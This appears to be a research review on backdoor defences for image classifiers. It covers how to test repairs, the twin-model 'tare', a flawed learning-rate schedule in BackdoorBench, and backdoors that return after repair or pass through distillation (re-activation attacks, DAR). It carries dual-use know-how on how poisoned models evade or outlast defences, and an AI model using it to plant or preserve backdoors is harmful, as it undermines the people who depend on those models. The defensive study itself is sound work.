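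It is easy to skip measuring how well the backdoor worked before the repair. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained eleven networks on data poisoned with the warping attack WaNet for *TARE*, a study of the downsides of backdoor defences. In three of the networks, the attack success rate was only 37% to 75%, although accuracy on ordinary images was normal. A repair tested on one of these three would have looked better than it was, because the backdoor was already weak.

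The training settings also matter. With the BackdoorBench software, plain fine-tuning removed a patch backdoor (attack success rate of at most 5%) from all eleven networks tested. In the researchers' own setup, which used a slightly different network and half the poison rate, fine-tuning with the same settings removed it from only one of eight.

A successful rehearsal with one trigger does not show that a defence will remove a backdoor that uses another. In the BackdoorBench tests, plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the patch backdoor in all 33 attempts, so a defender who had rehearsed only with a patch would have trusted all three. But the same methods succeeded in only one of 69 attempts against a blended pattern, an artificial reflection and two triggers hidden in the image's frequencies.

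A failed rehearsal is more informative than a successful one, because a repair that cannot remove a known backdoor should not be trusted to remove an unknown one. The defender should therefore choose attacks that are likely to defeat the repair. For PAD-FT, these include the chessboard pattern, which clipping barely weakens, and a poison rate of 1%, at which last-layer tuning has failed. The rehearsal should also include simple triggers, since Abad and colleagues found that the ordinary patch attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 after filtering with Compatibility Clustering.

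### What to measure

| Measurement | How to obtain it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Put the known trigger on test images from outside the target class | The backdoor still works |
| Share of triggered images restored to their true class | Use the same images | The repair has replaced the attacker's wrong answer with another wrong answer |
| Clean accuracy for each class | Use ordinary test images | The repair has disabled one class |
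| Loss of accuracy without a backdoor | Run the same repair on an unpoisoned network | The method damages every model |
| Run time | Time all steps, including data selection, on the same hardware as retraining | Retraining would have been as quick |
| Variation between runs | Repeat the training and the repair with different random seeds | One good result was luck |

A network that has lost everything it learned also has a low attack success rate, so Xu, Xu and Zhu count a removal as successful only if clean accuracy stays within 20 percentage points of its earlier value. This very generous limit is meant to exclude ruined models, and a defender would normally set a stricter one.

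Published studies often omit some of these measurements. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers. About 65% of those from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences reported the attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. About 5% of the papers gave run times, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor.

A single repair run can give a misleading result, though few defenders will want to repeat it many times. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against a patch attack on CIFAR-100, at a poison rate of 0.5%. Accuracy was stable for most methods, but the attack success rate varied strongly for more than half of them.

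### Comparing the repaired model with a twin

A repair can lower accuracy because removing the backdoor is difficult, or because the method lowers the accuracy of any model. To separate the two effects, Xu, Xu and Zhu train a twin of the victim model with the same settings and random seed but without the poisoned data, then run the same repair on both. They call the twin's drop in accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts.

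BackdoorBench does not accept a poison rate of zero, so most of the twins were trained with ten poisoned images, or with only one if ten were enough to have an effect. A twin qualifies only if its attack success rate is below 5%. In tests with no poisoned images, the tare differed by at most 0.35 points.

For plain fine-tuning against the patch attack, the subtraction is

1.01 − 0.13 = 0.88

The repair lowered the victim's accuracy by 1.01 points and the twin's by 0.13. About an eighth of the reported loss would therefore have occurred without a backdoor. The other methods differ widely. The figures below are averages over up to eleven pairs of networks, in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain:

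| Repair | Loss on the victim | Loss on the twin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

SAU fine-tunes a model on images that fool both it and the backdoored original, and ANP removes units that react strongly to small disturbances. SAU, I-BAU and fine-pruning damaged the clean network more than the backdoored one. The extreme case was Anti-Backdoor Learning, which lowered the clean network's accuracy by 33 points, presumably because the low-loss examples it unlearns are ordinary, easy images in a clean dataset.

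Before fine-tuning, the twin had an accuracy of 93.7% and the victim 91.6%, so the last column cannot simply be read as the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. After fine-tuning, they had about 93.6% and 90.6%, so the gap had grown from about two points to about three. If the initial gap counts as damage that a good repair should have undone, poisoning lowered accuracy by 2.94 points instead of 0.88. Xu, Xu and Zhu show that the right figure cannot be determined from these measurements, so they report both and do not correct the published one.

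The tare is useful without this correction, especially to someone who only suspects a backdoor. If p is the probability that the model has one, the expected loss of accuracy is

(1 − p) × loss on the twin + p × loss on the victim

With p = 0.1, SAU would lose 2.6 points (0.9 × 2.70 + 0.1 × 1.39) and NAD only 0.5. If the model certainly has the backdoor, SAU loses fewer points than NAD. The researchers found a few such reversals in ranking for the patch attack, but none that held up for the blended or warping attack.

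The accuracy that a clean network loses to a defence also depends on the size of the clean set. In the researchers' own setup, fine-pruning lowered a clean network's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Accuracy losses from two papers are therefore comparable only if the defenders had similar amounts of data.

A defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned cannot build an exact twin of a suspicious model, but can substitute an independently trained clean model with the same settings. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and SAU, the substitute's average error was 0.12 to 0.68 points, which is too large to measure a tare of 0.13 points but small enough to detect one of several points. For the other four methods in the comparison, the error was 1.6 to 6.8 points, so the defender would have to average several models. A defender with no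 clean data would need a similar public dataset from a source they trust, and the result would be only a rough guide.

### Repairs that seemed to improve the model

Some papers report that a repaired network is more accurate than the victim model. Xu, Xu and Zhu traced many of these gains to the learning-rate schedule in BackdoorBench.

Training usually starts with large steps and ends with small ones, which lets the weights settle. By default, BackdoorBench uses a cosine schedule for this. With a starting learning rate η₀ and T epochs, the rate at epoch t is

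η = ½ η₀ (1 + cos(πt / T))

The learning rate is half its starting value after 50 of 100 epochs and about 2% of it after 90. For WaNet and two other attacks, the benchmark schedules reductions at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400, but training stops at epoch 100, so the rate never falls. This schedule comes from the attacks' original training runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, which the benchmark shortened without moving the reductions.

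The resulting networks are undertrained. Fine-tuning them for another 100 epochs on clean images continues their training, so accuracy rises whether or not there is a backdoor to remove. To test this explanation, the three researchers exchanged the schedules of WaNet and the patch attack and changed nothing else. The last column gives the average effect of plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on the unpoisoned twins:

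| Attack settings | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before repair | Change after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as supplied | Never falls | 91.5% | +1.84 points |
| WaNet, exchanged | Cosine | 94.2% | −0.78 points |
| Patch, as supplied | Cosine | 93.7% | −0.50 points |
| Patch, exchanged | Never falls | 91.1% | +2.08 points |

The gain followed the schedule in both directions. It also appeared with a different attack, dataset and network, although the researchers' more exact predictions of accuracy after repair were often wrong.

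They then read 48 papers that propose defences and found two whose claim that the defence does not reduce accuracy depends on the undertrained models. One proposes TSBD, which finds suspicious units by making the model unlearn clean images. On an unpoisoned twin, TSBD raised accuracy by 1.11 points with the faulty schedule but lowered it by 2.59 points with the cosine schedule. Only one person classified the papers, so the count is less certain than the experimental results.

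The schedule distorts averages across attacks and any comparison with the unrepaired model. It does not change how the defences rank against a single attack, because they all start from the same victim model. A defender can avoid this distortion by checking that the rehearsal network has finished training before repairing it.

### PAD-FT and the 5% limit

Xu, Xu and Zhu measure how much removing a backdoor harms a network only when the attack success rate after repair is at most 5%. Xu, Gu and Sakurai report six CIFAR-10 results for PAD-FT, and none meets this condition, with rates from 6.6% to 10.5%. Sampling error cannot explain the excess, because the margin of error with about 9,000 triggered test images is roughly half a percentage point. The only result in their CIFAR-10 comparison that meets the condition is DBD's 4.95% against WaNet at a poison rate of 5%.

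The limit is a convention, which Xu, Xu and Zhu chose because it is far below the rates of 96% to 97% that their backdoored models reached before repair. It is still reasonable, since the models' CIFAR-10 twins had rates of 0.6% to 4.5% without any repair. By this standard, PAD-FT weakened the backdoor on CIFAR-10 but did not remove it, with an average loss of eight points. How large the loss would be if the backdoor were removed remains unknown.

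All six CIFAR-100 results pass easily, with attack success rates below 0.5%. For the blended attack at a 10% poison rate, the repair lowered accuracy by 18.9 points, just under the 20-point limit used to identify ruined models.

The learning-rate schedule may also partly explain PAD-FT's results for WaNet. On CIFAR-10, the WaNet models, trained with BackdoorBench's settings, were the least accurate before repair. They then seemed to lose less accuracy under PAD-FT than the other models, 3.7 points at a poison rate of 10% compared with 6.5 for the patch attack and 10.3 for the blended attack. In tests by Xu, Xu and Zhu, the cosine schedule raised the starting accuracy of WaNet models by 2.6 points. However, the WaNet models on CIFAR-100 were the most accurate before repair, which does not fit this explanation. A twin for each attack would settle this and show how much accuracy a clean model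 loses under PAD-FT.

### What happened when reviewers ran the defences themselves

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues published the largest independent check of backdoor defences so far. They reviewed the literature and ran more than 3,000 experiments with about 15 defences, five attacks, four network architectures and three datasets. The successful runs alone took over 170 days of computing time.

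About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.

On ImageNet-1K, most defences either left the backdoor working or, like NAD and I-BAU, reduced accuracy to almost zero. Compatibility Clustering and two other methods did not finish within ten hours. Only Meta-Sift worked. It selects clean images by training on one part of the data and testing on the rest. After its use, attack success rates were at most 1%, and accuracies were roughly 66% to 80%.

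On CIFAR-100, a much smaller dataset, Meta-Sift was one of the worst. The table shows averages over the attacks and architectures:

| Defence on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, 5% poison | Attack success rate, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 68.3% | 61.8% | 20.5% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 62.2% | 22.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 53.3% | 17.9% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 38.6% | 25.9% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 12.2% | 47.5% |
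| BadExpert | 82.4% | 82.2% | 87.9% |

PDB plants a harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's, Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a part of the network that is later replaced, and BadExpert is designed to detect inputs that contain the trigger. None of the six defences combined high accuracy with a low attack success rate. Under the clean-label attack Narcissus, Meta-Sift's accuracy fell to single digits, while Trap and Replace retained about 53% accuracy with an attack success rate of 22%.

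Meta-Sift was just as inaccurate without poison, so poison cannot be the main cause of the low accuracy. Meta-Sift only selects images, so someone still has to train or repair a network with them, and a small selection from 100 classes may be too little to train on. With Meta-Sift, the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 rose from 8% at a poison rate of 0.5% to 23% at 1% and 68% at 20%. A plausible explanation is that an attacker who relabels 1% of the dataset already fills about half of the target class with poison, which is the level at which Meta-Sift failed in its developers' own tests.

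The same reasoning makes the success on ImageNet-1K puzzling. Each class has about 1,300 images, so even a poison rate of 0.5% would add about 6,400 poisoned images to the target class, making up far more than half of it. Something other than accurate selection may therefore have protected those models. If they started from weights trained elsewhere and saw few selected images, they may not have learned the trigger. The review measured the finished models, not the share of clean images in each selection, so its results neither confirm nor refute the claim that Meta-Sift selects only clean images.

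Abad and colleagues used each defence with its default settings, which they acknowledge probably underestimates some methods. However, a defender without the trigger is in much the same position, because they cannot tune the settings to lower the attack success rate.

### Backdoors that return after a repair

A low attack success rate can also be temporary. In their 2024 paper on superficial safety, Min and colleagues repaired backdoored networks with several methods, then briefly trained them further on data that included a few triggered images. The backdoors came back quickly. On average, the extra training raised the attack success rate by about 82 percentage points in networks repaired with ANP and 85 in those repaired with FST, the method that moves the last layer away from its old weights. Clean networks that received the same extra training did not acquire the backdoor.

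If a team keeps updating its repaired model with images from the same doubtful source, the old backdoor may return, even if the images include too few poisoned ones to plant a backdoor in a new model.

Fine-tuning the victim model on images with the real trigger and correct labels was one kind of repair that did last. The attack success rate stayed low after the extra training, averaging 2% to 3% on CIFAR-10. A defender who has found enough triggered images can imitate this by correcting their labels and including them in the repair. If the trigger is a simple patch, the defender may also be able to copy it onto other images.

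In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) studied attackers who cannot change the repaired model but can alter their trigger slightly. On CIFAR-10, the original triggers succeeded on average 4.4% of the time after FT-SAM and 2.4% after FST. Altered triggers succeeded about 96% of the time after either repair when the attacker knew the model's weights. When the attacker could only query the model, the rates were 75% after FT-SAM and 55% after FST.

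These figures overstate how much of the original backdoor remained. Similar alterations also fooled networks that nobody had poisoned, as ordinary adversarial examples do:

| Dataset, PreAct-ResNet18 | Attacker knows the weights: clean model | Attacker knows the weights: repaired model | Queries only: clean model | Queries only: repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
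| GTSRB | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

On CIFAR-10, a repaired model was only slightly more vulnerable than a clean one. The difference was large on Tiny-ImageNet, which is stronger evidence that a backdoor remained.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also compared the activations of the units most involved in the backdoor before and after repair. On their scale, zero means these units respond to triggered images as they do in a clean model, and one means they respond as in the backdoored model. Models repaired with FST had high values despite their low attack success rates, while those repaired with SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU had lower values. A rehearsal provides the backdoored and repaired models for this comparison, and an unpoisoned network can serve as the clean model.

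Neither study tested PAD-FT. The feature extractor in a model repaired with PAD-FT can still respond to the trigger, so further training that loosens the clipping bounds or changes the last layer might restore the backdoor.

### Attempts to make the repair last

Min and colleagues propose path-aware minimisation (PAM), which pushes the repaired model further away from the victim. Let W₀ be the victim's weights and W the current ones. Before each training step, PAM moves part of the way back towards the victim:

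W̃ = W + ρ (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

The method computes the gradient at W̃ and uses it to update W. The backdoor is stronger at W̃, so the gradient there contains more information about how to remove it. ρ sets the distance between W and W̃, and the researchers suggest choosing it so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed minimum, such as 92% on CIFAR-10.

The training data consist of clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, both with correct labels. After the repair, the researchers again trained the models briefly on data with a few triggered images:

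| Dataset | Accuracy before and after repair | Attack success rate after repair | Attack success rate after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four tests | 89.6–94.6%, 87.8–92.7% | 1.2–2.2% | 3.7–5.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8%, 75.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 73.1%, 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

The figures are averages over three or four attacks. Min and colleagues write that the average rate after further training is below 4.5% on all three datasets, but it is higher on Tiny-ImageNet and in three of the four CIFAR-10 tests. In the worst individual cases, the rate was about 14%. PAM is still much better than the other repairs they tested. However, it needs clean images both for training and for reconstructing the trigger, which is its main drawback for a defender without a clean reference set.

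Zhu, Liang and Wu tried to defend against altered triggers by adding random noise to every input, but this worked poorly. With enough noise to reduce an FT-SAM model's accuracy to 70%, the attack still succeeded 75% of the time. With little noise, accuracy stayed at 92%, but the attack succeeded 91% of the time.

### A backdoor that clean images can pass on

A defender can also replace the suspicious model through knowledge distillation, which trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the old model's outputs on clean images. This normally removes a backdoor because clean images do not contain the trigger, so the student never learns how the old model responds to it.

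*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes an exception called DAR. Its triggers are patterns that already occur in many ordinary images, so clean images can activate the backdoor during distillation, and the student learns it. On ImageNet, four conventional backdoors had attack success rates below 1% in the students, while two versions of DAR kept rates of 94.8% to 99.0%.

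The result depends on the images used to train the student. The attack success rate was zero when Lee and colleagues distilled on a subset of ImageNet that excluded the target class, but 100% when they used photographs from another collection. Using images from a different source is therefore not enough to remove the backdoor.

None of the five existing repair methods worked against both versions of DAR on both networks. CLP, which prunes sensitive channels, reduced one version's success rate to zero on both networks but left the other's at 97% or more. Plain fine-tuning reduced the second version's success rate to 3.0% on a ResNet-18, but accuracy fell from 68.2% to 54.7%. On a ResNet-50, the second version still succeeded 99.8% of the time after fine-tuning.

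In DAR, the attacker controls the training of the original model, so the attack mainly threatens people who reuse models from strangers. It relies on wrong labels in the original training data, which a team with access to those data might notice, but someone who only downloads the finished model can't see them.

Lee and colleagues propose no dedicated remedy, but their experiment without the target class suggests one for a defender who has already identified that class, for example with MM-BD. The defender could distil the other classes from the old model and train the student on the suspected class using images with independently verified labels. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would require some data the defender can trust.
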